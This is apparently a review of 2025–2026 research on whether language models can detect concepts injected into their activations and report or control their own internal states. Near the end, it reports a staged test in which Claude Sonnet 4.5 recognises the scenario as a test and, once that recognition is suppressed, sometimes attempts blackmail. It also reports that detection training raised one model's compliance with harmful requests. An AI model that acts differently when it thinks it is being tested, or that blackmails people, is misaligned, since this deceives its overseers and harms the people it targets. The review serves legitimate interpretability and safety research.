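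A model could answer the user's question by rereading the sentence and judging whether "bread" fits. In that case, changing the earlier activations but not the sentence should have little effect on its answer. The result suggests that the model instead uses what it computed before the word appeared. Lindsey describes this as checking a prior intention, though the intention may be only a stored prediction of the next word.

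Such a check failed in this experiment because the state the model consulted was false, and the model took responsibility for a word it had not chosen. The most effective layer was slightly past the middle of the model. The layer that worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect in this experiment, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

### Detecting an injection that has ended

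In the standard procedure, the vector is still acting on the model while it answers. Kulveit and colleagues instead added a vector to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B while it processed an opening message and a fixed reply, then removed the vector before asking the model about an injection. Any trace of the injection could remain only in the model's cached computations from the earlier turn.

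They fixed the opening words of the model's answer as "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes", averaged over nine concepts. With a plain description of the set-up, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. They then added a document arguing that transformers can access their earlier states, with an explanation of how the cache makes this possible and the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one.

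The same document had the opposite effect on another model, so this result doesn't establish that the first model needed to learn how introspection works. Each accuracy listed below is the average of the results with and without an injection, so chance is 50%.

| Model | No document | Document on AI introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

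The wording of the question mattered too. When Kulveit and colleagues asked Qwen 32B whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", it reached 68% with no document and 84% with meaningless filler text. This question is easier because a model could answer it from the concept's ordinary effect on its processing, without detecting any interference. In another version, they falsely told the model that they had altered its weights. It did about as well as with the true description, which suggests that it could not tell what kind of change they had made.

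In their control tests, injection shifted the answers to questions with obvious answers by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random noise of the same size had almost no effect. But injection shifted the answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In some conditions, these answers shifted more than the answer to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from injection shifting any answer the model is unsure of.

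### From the injection to the answer

Macar and colleagues traced detection through Gemma 3 27B, injecting 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. They used transcoders, which approximate a model's feed-forward networks with many separate features that researchers can label and switch off. They identified two groups of features:

- Gate features push the model towards "No". They are most active when nobody has injected anything.
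- Evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms for "granite", and others to general features of text, such as interjections.

The evidence carriers suppress the gates, which otherwise support the model's default "No". To test this, Macar and colleagues reset the top gates to their normal values during an injection, which cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied gate values from injected runs into normal ones, the model falsely claimed a detection up to 25.1% of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the strongest gate. Features that promote "Yes" had no comparable effect.

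The gating pattern was much weaker in the base model. To see when the ability appears, the researchers compared published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of training. After training on example replies, the model still claimed to detect an injection more often when there was none than when there was one. The ability appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. The detection rate was then 9.8 percentage points higher than the false alarm rate. Retraining with the better and worse labels shuffled removed nearly all of this advantage. No single subject in the training data was necessary for the ability to appear.

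A model's default denials can hide some of its ability to notice internal changes. Suppressing Gemma's tendency to refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a related division of labour in smaller models. The prompt lists ten labeled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of these tokens or at none, and the model has to give that token's label or answer "none". They read the answer from the scores for the first output token, so the model cannot use its own reply as a clue and no second model has to interpret the reply.

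| Model | Correct position after an injection | Correct "none" without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. These averages cover six kinds of label and only concepts that had worked well in a preliminary round, so they describe favourable cases. Results also varied widely. For example, when the labels were digits in a random order, Llama correctly answered "none" on just 13% of the trials without an injection.

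In each model, Zou and colleagues identify a set of 32 "gate heads", attention heads in the middle layers that affect whether the model reports a position at all. One or two "router heads" in a later layer help determine which position it names. To test this, they copied gate-head outputs from a run with an injection at one position and router-head outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router-head run on 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate-head run on 3% to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal values suppressed reports even when the router heads still carried the position.

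The two studies differ on which components matter. Macar and colleagues found that disabling whole attention layers barely affected detection, whereas Zou and colleagues' account relies entirely on attention heads. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Macar and colleagues kept the vector active at the position where the model answers. Zou and colleagues changed one earlier token, so attention had to carry the information to the answer.

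Both circuits do more than make the model say an injected word. In Gemma 3 27B, many different vectors activate different evidence carriers but suppress the same gates, so the circuit generalises across kinds of abnormality. Singh and colleagues would require this of a genuine monitor. They would also want later computations to use the signal, for example to hedge, but neither study tested for that.

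### A general push towards "yes"

Some critics accept part of the case for introspection. The forum post *Introspection or entropy*, which includes a replication on an open model, accepts that injection experiments provide evidence of accuracy and grounding. The main objections are about what the model detects, and whether it detects anything.

An injection might make "yes" a more likely answer to every question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B. Before any injection, the model's score for "YES" on the detection question was 3.96 below its score for "NO", or odds of about 1 to 52. A strong injection at the first layer raised the score for "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on that question and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two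 changes were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999.

The whole effect came from the general push toward "YES", which on average was too weak to make "YES" the more likely answer. The usual scoring would still have made this model look very capable, because its accuracy reached 97.3% once the researchers corrected for its initial preference for "NO".

The result does not carry over directly to larger models. Lindsey ran the same kind of control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found little sign of a general push toward "yes" in Qwen3 235B or Llama 3.1 405B. They also tried questions closer to the original prompt, which drew more false claims. At one setting, the injected Qwen model claimed to feel as though it had hands on 29% of trials, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump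 was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

Ordinary factual questions would not reveal this kind of push, because it depends on the prompt's strange subject. Lederman and Mahowald still found layers where claims about the model itself clearly outnumbered all the false claims, and they count the difference as introspection. That seems reasonable, but the raw detection rates from such experiments are probably too high.

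A better answer to the objection is to ask a question that can't be answered "yes". Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked Llama 3.1 8B which one. It answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. When asked which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, it was correct up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could do both only when the injection was in the early layers. Both tasks also presupposed an injection, so they tested only whether the model could locate injections or compare their strength. Zou and colleagues also tested whether a model could detect an injection by including "none" among the answers.

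Macar and colleagues give evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that detection depends only on how far a vector points in some "yes" direction. Among pairs of concepts that Gemma 3 27B detected easily, both differences between the concept vectors, A − B and B − A, triggered a detection in 23.3% of cases. These differences point in opposite directions, so at most one of them could trigger a detection if this version were right. A "yes" direction may therefore contribute to detection, but it cannot be the whole mechanism.

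### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald mainly claim that models notice an injection without having access to its content. They injected 821 concepts into each of two models, Qwen and Llama. At the best layers, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent answers. Neither model ever identified the injected concept correctly more than 14% of the time. Neither gave a false alarm, but there were only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

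The models' wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words rather than words resembling the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3%. If the models had partial access to the content, their wrong guesses should at least resemble the injected concept, with "ocean" perhaps producing "river".

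Other experiments separated detection from naming:

- The researchers replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept word, such as "Bread". Correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen, and detection by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection when the reply began. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at later layers it mentioned the concept much less often.
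- They recorded where in Qwen's reply the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. When the guess is correct, it is mostly because the vector keeps pushing the model towards the concept. They compare this with an influential 1977 theory by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people often invent plausible explanations for their own behaviour.

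The cached-injection experiment seems to contradict them. Kulveit and colleagues gave Qwen 32B a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and checked which number its late layers favoured. A perfect match would carry log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of information about the injected concept. They measured 1.05 bits with the document on introspection and up to 1.66 bits with other prompts. In the best case, the match was 99.9% for "programming", but the model never identified "cats" or "bread".

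These results are compatible, because information about a concept can remain in the activations without the model detecting that it was injected. Lederman and Mahowald make this point, and Kulveit and colleagues accept it. In their own data, information about the concept was greatest under a prompt where detection was at chance. Macar and colleagues likewise found that naming the concept depends on later layers and overlaps only weakly with detecting the injection.

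A signal that something has changed would still be useful as a warning, even if it didn't identify the change. But an assistant cannot base a rating such as "frustration 6 out of 10" on it, because that requires distinguishing frustration from confusion or from an injected concept such as bread.

### Tampering or an odd prompt?

A trial with an injection differs from a normal trial in two ways: someone has changed the model's activations, and the model is in an unusual state. The standard experiment doesn't show which of these the model reports. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, which makes the model's state unusual through text alone. They tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and relates everything to it.

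Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B passed the standard test, detecting a fair number of injected thoughts and raising few false alarms. They also frequently reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition, an understandable mistake because the only other option was to report that nothing had happened. The researchers then added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and chose the injection option too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely passed the standard test and failed the three-answer version. Qwen2.5 72B hardly ever reported an injection.

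Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Kulveit and colleagues' finding that a false description of the intervention worked about as well as the true one supports this. Lindsey's experiment with the injected word and the sentence asked Claude models to reproduce both, not to decide what kind of interference had taken place, so it does not show the opposite for Claude. Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's internals, so nobody has published a gaslight test of the models with the strongest original results.

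Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection. They see no reason to require that the model also know where an internal change came from, provided that the change causes the report by an internal route and the report is not a direct translation of the injected concept. They also added the concept words to the list of candidate tokens without an injection, and the models rarely picked them out, which rules out the idea that the words alone attract reports. The test is mild, though, because an extra word in a list is far less odd than a prompt declaring an obsession.

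Singh and colleagues grant that a real monitor might represent a state correctly without identifying its origin, so a model that fails their test may still have a monitor. Failing does undermine the more specific claim that these models can detect tampering with their activations. An assistant that cannot tell tampering from a strange message would flag ordinary users as well as attackers.

### Replications and what they mean for architecture

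Results from the same open model can differ sharply. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes a search across layers and strengths that found no case meeting Lindsey's strict criterion. Lederman and Mahowald had found correct identifications in that model at every layer they tested, at rates of up to 12.9%. Their scoring may explain part of the gap, because they instructed the grading model to be "extremely lenient" about correct names and later found it sometimes too permissive.

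The broadest check so far is Shiller's review, published on 4 December 2026 by Eleos AI, an organisation that studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Shiller reran the existing experiments, tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection, and examined whether a model's accuracy is related to its tendency to deny that an AI has mental states. Shiller concludes that other factors can produce much of the apparent introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

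The conclusion is firmest for open models, because outsiders can't inject vectors into the company-owned models that are the most plausible candidates for real introspection. Shiller reasonably argues that researchers inside those companies now have to show that their models are different. Lindsey's controls on Opus 4.1 answer the objection that injection simply makes the model more likely to say "yes", but they don't address the gaslight test or the prompt-specific push toward "yes" that Lederman and Mahowald found.

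Every model in these experiments is an ordinary transformer, with no loop, stored state or component built to represent itself. Any ability they have to notice a change therefore needs no new architecture, and Macar and colleagues raised it considerably by training a single added vector. A dedicated component could still be worthwhile if it made the ability reliable. Qwen 32B scores between chance and 84% depending on the wording of the prompt, so a "no" from it is weak evidence that nobody has interfered with it.

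Injection is also artificial. An assistant that becomes frustrated after five insults would reach that state through its normal processing, without anyone adding a vector. A mechanism that detects departures from normal processing might miss such a state.

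## Can a standard model read and control its own ordinary states?

States that arise from a conversation, such as doubt about an answer, are harder to study than injected concepts, because a model can often report them correctly just by judging the text. Researchers who study these states therefore spend much of their effort ruling out that explanation.

### Labels made from activations

In human neurofeedback, people watch a live readout of their brain activity and learn to change it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted this to language models, as "in-context neurofeedback", in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*. They run many sentences through a model, record the activations for each one and project them onto a chosen direction to get one number per sentence. They then label each sentence 0 or 1 by comparing its number with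 a threshold. In a fresh run, they show the model some sentences with their labels and ask it to label a new one.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the procedure. Suppose the direction is w = (2, −1) and the threshold is 1.

| Sentence | Activation h | Projection w·h | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| I gave my brother half of my lunch | (3, 1) | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 |
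| I blamed my brother for the window I broke | (1, 4) | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 |
| I drove my brother to the station | (2, 1) | 4 − 1 = 3 | 1 |

The model gets the first two labels and has to predict the third. It could do this by detecting where its own activation falls along w, or by matching the labels to the acts, since the kind act was labeled 1 and the unkind act 0.

Ji-An and colleagues used one direction from a classifier they had trained to separate moral from immoral acts. The others were principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They included some later components because these have no clear meaning, which should make the labels harder to guess from the text. The models predicted labels better than chance, and Ji-An and colleagues concluded that the models can monitor their own activations.

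### A classifier that never sees the activations

Singh and colleagues tested whether the text alone is enough to predict the labels. For the principal components, they trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, which are the token vectors before any layer has processed them. Given the same number of labelled sentences as Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers matched or beat it.

For the moral direction, they shuffled the moral labels before fitting the classifier. This still gives a direction in the model's activations, and a model with access to it could in principle predict every label, but the direction is no longer related to morality. Llama's accuracy fell from well above chance to nearly what it would get by always giving the more common label. A 70-billion-parameter Llama and a Qwen model gave similar results.

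The first result shows that a model can succeed without introspection, but it doesn't show that the models relied on the text, since two methods can reach the same accuracy. The second result is harder to dismiss, although the test is demanding. People can report that they are hungry, but not that some arbitrary set of their neurons is firing more than usual. A model might similarly have access to a few states that its later layers use, but not to a random direction. The two controls remove the evidence for privileged access without showing that models lack it.

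### Reports on competing answers

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied a state less obvious from the text. They asked factual questions together with a false claim, for instance that according to an encyclopedia the capital of France is New York. Both Paris and New York can then be present in the activations while the model reasons. To measure them, the researchers took the activation at one layer and position and inserted it in place of "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then mentioned Paris, they counted a hit for Paris. The share of hits across layers and positions is that answer's "belief dominance".

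Belief dominance affects what the model does. Amplifying the answer that the model had not chosen moved its final preference in the intended direction in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

They then sorted the scores into low, middle and high, showed the model 30 labelled examples and asked it to label other questions. Singh and colleagues responded with classifiers that received only the input embeddings for the names of the question's subject and the false answer.

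| Model and answer | Model's own prediction | Classifier with two names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, true answer | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 27B, false answer | 42% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, true answer | 46% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, false answer | 54% | 55% |

Random guessing would give 33%, but the labels were unevenly distributed, and in some cases a model could reach about 56% by always giving the most common one. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore also report an F1 score averaged over the three labels, which penalises that strategy. The models scored 0.40 to 0.46, compared with 0.17 to 0.24 for the strategy, so they learned more than which label was most common.

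The names evidently carry most of the information needed. Singh and colleagues suspect that the relevant factor is how common a name is, which affects how well models recall facts about it. Their comparison is not quite even, because they used half of the 900 examples for training, while the models saw only 30. It shows that the information is in the input, but not that a model could learn to extract it from the names with so few examples.

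Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran two further tests that address this objection more directly. In the first, each model also predicted labels computed from the other model's activations. Where the two models' labels differed, both models predicted their own labels better than the other's. A reader with only the text should show no such preference, so this is evidence of an advantage specific to the model itself. The advantage need not come from monitoring, though. Llama's labels depend partly on how familiar Llama is with a name, and that familiarity also affects how Llama processes the name when predicting the label. Running the two-name classifiers on these disputed questions, with 30 examples each, would show how much of the advantage they leave unexplained.

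In the second test, they injected an activation that encoded the false answer, without changing the text. Gemma then rated the false answer's dominance "high" in 47% of cases instead of 17%, and the true answer's in 23% instead of 35%. Injecting an unrelated answer made little difference. The reports therefore depend on the activations, not on the text alone. But Singh and colleagues point out that if the model estimates dominance from the names, injecting a name will change the estimate much as putting a different name in the prompt would. This design tests privileged access better than the original one and gives some evidence for it, but it doesn't show that the model represents how strong its beliefs are. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues agree that showing that would take a study of the mechanism.

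They also looked for monitoring that affects behaviour, using a score for internal conflict. If a and b are the dominance of the two answers at one position, the conflict there is a × b × (1 − |a − b|). Two answers at 0.5 give 0.25, while answers at 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.018. When they told Llama to trust the user if a conflict arose, it adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When they told it to trust its own knowledge, it did so in 11% of low-conflict cases and 7% of high-conflict ones. The model may be detecting the conflict and applying the instruction, but the same pattern could arise without a monitor, because any instruction should have more effect when two answers are nearly balanced.

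### Predicting its own behaviour

Researchers can make the same comparison between self and other with behaviour, which is easier to measure than activations. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, built a benchmark with four tasks, all without written reasoning:

- The model predicts which word will come first, second or up to tenth in its reply.
- It predicts what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning at length.
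- It picks out which of five versions of a question led to a reply it gave.
- It writes ten clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model has to guess the word.

On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). Scores on the first task ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. All the models scored above 90% on the clue task, so it barely distinguishes them.

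A model can have this sort of advantage without a meta-level state. It can predict its third word by starting to compute the reply, and a copy of it will share its associations with a clue. The dilemmas are more interesting because the model decides only after a long chain of thought. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. However, Naphade and colleagues also examined the internals of Qwen3 32B and found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more widely over the prompt. Copying this attention pattern into the immediate-answer run accounted for 23.9% of the difference between the predictions and the immediate answers. The researchers conjecture that the wider spread leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the prediction improves because the model considers more of the dilemma, and the model need not have read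 any of its own states.

### Control when the target is hidden

Ji-An and colleagues also claimed that models can control their activations. When they asked a model to imitate label 1, the sentences it wrote scored higher on the probe than when they asked for label 0, but writing a kind sentence is enough to produce this result. In another version, they replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence, and the activations still shifted. Aoki and colleagues argue that the model may have been planning its own sentence, which left traces in the activations at the replaced words.

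In their own design, they told a model to repeat one given sentence at every turn, which kept its output fixed, and to maximise a score without being told what it measured. In the first condition, the model received the score 100p, rounded down, after each turn, where p was a probe's estimate of the probability that, for instance, the sentence was positive. In the second condition, it received 100 minus that score, and in the third, a random number. A model that controls its activations should raise the probe's estimate in the first condition and lower it in the second.

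After 50 turns, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a significant difference in the expected direction. All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation in probe output. Of the 45, 24 came from sentiment and only 8 from true-or-false statements. For sentiment at the middle layer, the probe output rose in all three conditions, including the one with random scores.

Aoki and colleagues hid the target successfully, since nobody could tell from the conversation which feature the score tracked. But the model also reads the scores as text, and they differ between conditions. Because the probe output for sentiment drifted upwards everywhere, scores tended to rise in the first condition and fall in the second. A run of good scores might by itself make the activations more positive, which would produce a small effect even if the model had no control over them.

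The failures are also hard to interpret, because learning by trial and error requires trials that differ. Human brain activity varies from moment to moment, but these models repeated one sentence with no random sampling, so their activations could change only as the list of scores grew. Aoki and colleagues accept that failing the task does not rule out the ability. The experiment is weak evidence both for and against it.

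### Control when the target has a name

Lindsey ran a simpler test on Claude models, asking them to write a fixed sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. Their activations lined up more closely with the word's concept vector when they were told to think about it. Aoki and colleagues note that this doesn't require privileged access, because the prompt names the word. But the result shows that an instruction can change a model's activations while its output stays the same.

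A follow-up from Anthropic suggests which part of the activations such instructions reach. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the directions that a model can put into words, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, they computed

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

This matrix describes how a small change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at the same position or a later one. Averaging it over positions and 1,000 texts, then combining it with the matrix that converts the final vector into vocabulary scores, gives one direction for each token. On average, that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later. The averaging picks out what the model could say in many contexts rather than what it is about to say in one.

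Only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that such small combinations can form, which accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), says that nobody designed the J-space and that it emerged during training.

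When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting, "orange" became the top word in the J-space. When they told it to work out 3² − 2, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" at later layers. Other words, such as "thinking" and "focused", described the mental task itself.

Much of this effect comes from the prompt mentioning the concept at all. A mention alone raised the concept's activity almost as much as an instruction to focus on it, and "don't think about X" left it at about the same level. Prompts that called the concept irrelevant to the task are better evidence of control, because they brought its activity below the level of a mention alone in every model tested.

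The control does not extend to the rest of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a JavaScript program and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" became more active in the J-space, but a Python-code probe that excluded the J-space hardly responded, though it responded strongly to real Python code. If other models work the same way, this may partly explain why the models in Aoki and colleagues' experiment had so little effect on the probes, which read the whole activation.

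### The part of the activations that a model can report

The method looks for directions that affect words, so the J-space would be expected to influence reports. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether it influences reports more than other activity that encodes the same concept. They told the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby" made it answer "rugby". They then split concept vectors into a J-space part, which held only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder, and scaled both to the same size. Swapping the J-space parts put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainders. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the J-space, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

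The model uses the same directions in silent reasoning. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" is active although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 70% of the time.

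A model can also use information without having it available to report. Sonnet 4.5 continued texts with fixed line lengths and broke the lines at about the right place, with no numbers in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there. Changing those numbers from the forties to the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65, but a similar change had no effect on where the model broke its lines. So a model's self-report can be wrong even when its processing elsewhere is correct. This could also explain why shuffling the labels hurt the models in Singh and colleagues' experiment so much, because an arbitrary direction probably lies mostly outside the part that a model can report.

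### Monitoring without new parts

Some of the J-space's contents look like self-monitoring. When the researchers told the model not to think about a concept, the concept usually appeared there anyway, along with words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. Neither word appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of metacognition, but they have not shown that the failure causes these words. The instruction alone might produce them, and because the concept appeared in nearly every trial, there were hardly any successful suppressions for comparison.

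Another signal appeared when the researchers prefilled the model's answer with the option it had previously rejected, for example on whether to improve animal welfare or keep food cheap. The word "BUT" became active, much more than when they made the model state a wrong fact. Yet in 88% of cases, the model went on to argue for the prefilled option. Even if the signal is a form of monitoring, the model rarely acted on it.

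In other cases, the contents of the J-space clearly affected behaviour. In a staged scenario that tempts an assistant to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. Without intervention, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of runs it said the scenario was a test. After the directions for such words were removed, it said this in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

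A standard transformer can therefore report, reason with and partly control some of its internal states, without any component built for the purpose. It is less clear whether it represents these states as its own. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the J-space contains representations of other representations or only first-order information in a more accessible form.

The J-space is also poorly suited to holding a state for long. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in it at any point, and in a list sorted by topic, a new topic displaced the old one within a few words. The model can still use attention to retrieve earlier information that remains in the context.

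Developers can read the J-space with one matrix multiplication per layer, without asking the model anything. They could check whether "frustrated" is active when an assistant rates its frustration at 6 out of 10. As with a probe, finding it active wouldn't show whose frustration it was. Suppressing the J-space made Claude models' descriptions of both their own experience and that of a person waiting by the phone for bad news flatter and more mechanical.

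## Can training produce accurate self-reports without new components?

Besides improving prompts or adding components, developers can change a model's weights through further training. Two networks with identical layers can behave very differently if their training gave them different weights, so a model's poor self-reports don't show that its architecture is to blame.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, could track how accurate self-reports developed in OLMo 3 32B because its developers publish the weights from every stage of training. They injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had received it, so guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. They then trained a probe to identify the sentence from the model's activations. The probe was right 37.2% of the time even when the model's weights were random.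 After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe reached 98.3%, while the model still answered at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time.

Training changed the model's weights but not its layers, so the model learned to report without new components. The ability is less impressive if a simple probe can find the altered sentence in an untrained network, because the model may then need only to connect an obvious trace to the right digit. That requires much less than general access to its own states.

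### Learning to predict itself

According to van Duijn and colleagues, Binder and colleagues' *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A second model was trained on records of the first model's behaviour. The first model still predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second model did, which suggests that it used information the records did not contain.

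Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to describe directions in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, a good description of a direction that becomes active on "Tokyo" and "Paris" would be "city names". A judge model scored descriptions of directions that had not appeared in training from 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 on its own directions, ahead of Qwen3 8B at 70.3, but an older Llama of the same size scored 77.0 and the chat version of Llama 3.1 scored 77.1. The advantage seems to extend to any model with similar activations, not only the model being described.

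The set-up also differs from introspection. Li and colleagues insert the direction into the model's input as if it were a token, so the model interprets a vector it is given and doesn't have to monitor its own processing.

Ordinary training can produce self-prediction as a by-product. Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to answer 500 questions with randomly assigned words, then asked it what its first or second word would be. It learned to pick the right words from a list of 50, although its training contained no questions about itself. According to Naphade and colleagues, the model had learned to associate each prompt with a word, and a question about its reply to the prompt drew on the same association. This kind of self-prediction can be accurate without any representation of the model's current state.

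### Training a model to detect injections

Injected concepts again allow a stricter test. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned models to detect them. The first version, which appeared in November 2025 as *Training Introspective Behavior*, used a single model, DeepSeek 7B. Before training, the model detected 1.2% of injections and gave false alarms in 6.7% of trials without an injection.

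The training examples covered 40 concepts, such as "castle" and "spider". The vector was present only at the last token of the prompt, so the model had to carry the information forward while it wrote its reply. At the best strength, the trained model detected 19 of 20 concepts it had not seen in training and correctly named 17. It raised no false alarms in 60 control trials, though the true rate could still be as high as 6%. At the highest strength, it still detected 19 of the 20 concepts but correctly named only 11.

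These results meet the first three of Lindsey's criteria for this task. The reports were mostly accurate and depended on the injection, and the model wrote "I detect an injected thought" before it had written anything it could use as a clue. The study does not claim to meet the fourth criterion, metacognitive representation. The model might simply have learned to map an unusual vector to the nearest noun.

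The current version of the study covers seven models, 500 training concepts and 121 new ones. A quarter of its training examples inject one concept while the prompt suggests another, and others contain random noise or no injection.

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Correctly named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
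| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm on unaltered inputs. DeepSeek's detection rate is about half what it was in the first version. The two versions used different strengths and training data, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a result from only 20 concepts is less reliable in any case.

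Training did not need to build a new mechanism for this. In Gemma 2 9B, the disturbances caused by injecting different concept vectors gradually turn towards a shared direction through the later layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa calculated where a concept vector would end up and added the result directly at the last layer. This produced almost the same probability of a detection as a normal injection (0.503 compared with 0.502), while adding the original vector there gave only 0.326. The model already transformed injected vectors in a similarly predictable way before fine-tuning. Training mainly changed where the vectors ended up, so that they made the model report a detection.

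However, learning to detect steering did not help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa asked five models factual questions while steering them towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after detection training, and Gemma's rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the increase arose because the original models produced gibberish under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. In the terms of the metacognition literature, training improved monitoring but not control.

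Detection training also damaged other abilities. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the learned changes at 70% strength raised the score to 66.5% and still left detection at 77%. The Qwen models lost less, but Qwen 2.5 32B went from complying with 1% of harmful requests before training to 23% afterwards, even without steering.

### Do the report and the behaviour share a cause?

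A trained report can be accurate for the wrong reason. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, warn about stored self-knowledge, such as the learned statement "I am risk-seeking". Such a statement may be true in familiar situations but fail in new ones, because training can't supply a statement for every situation. A report grounded in the model's actual internal state would avoid this problem.

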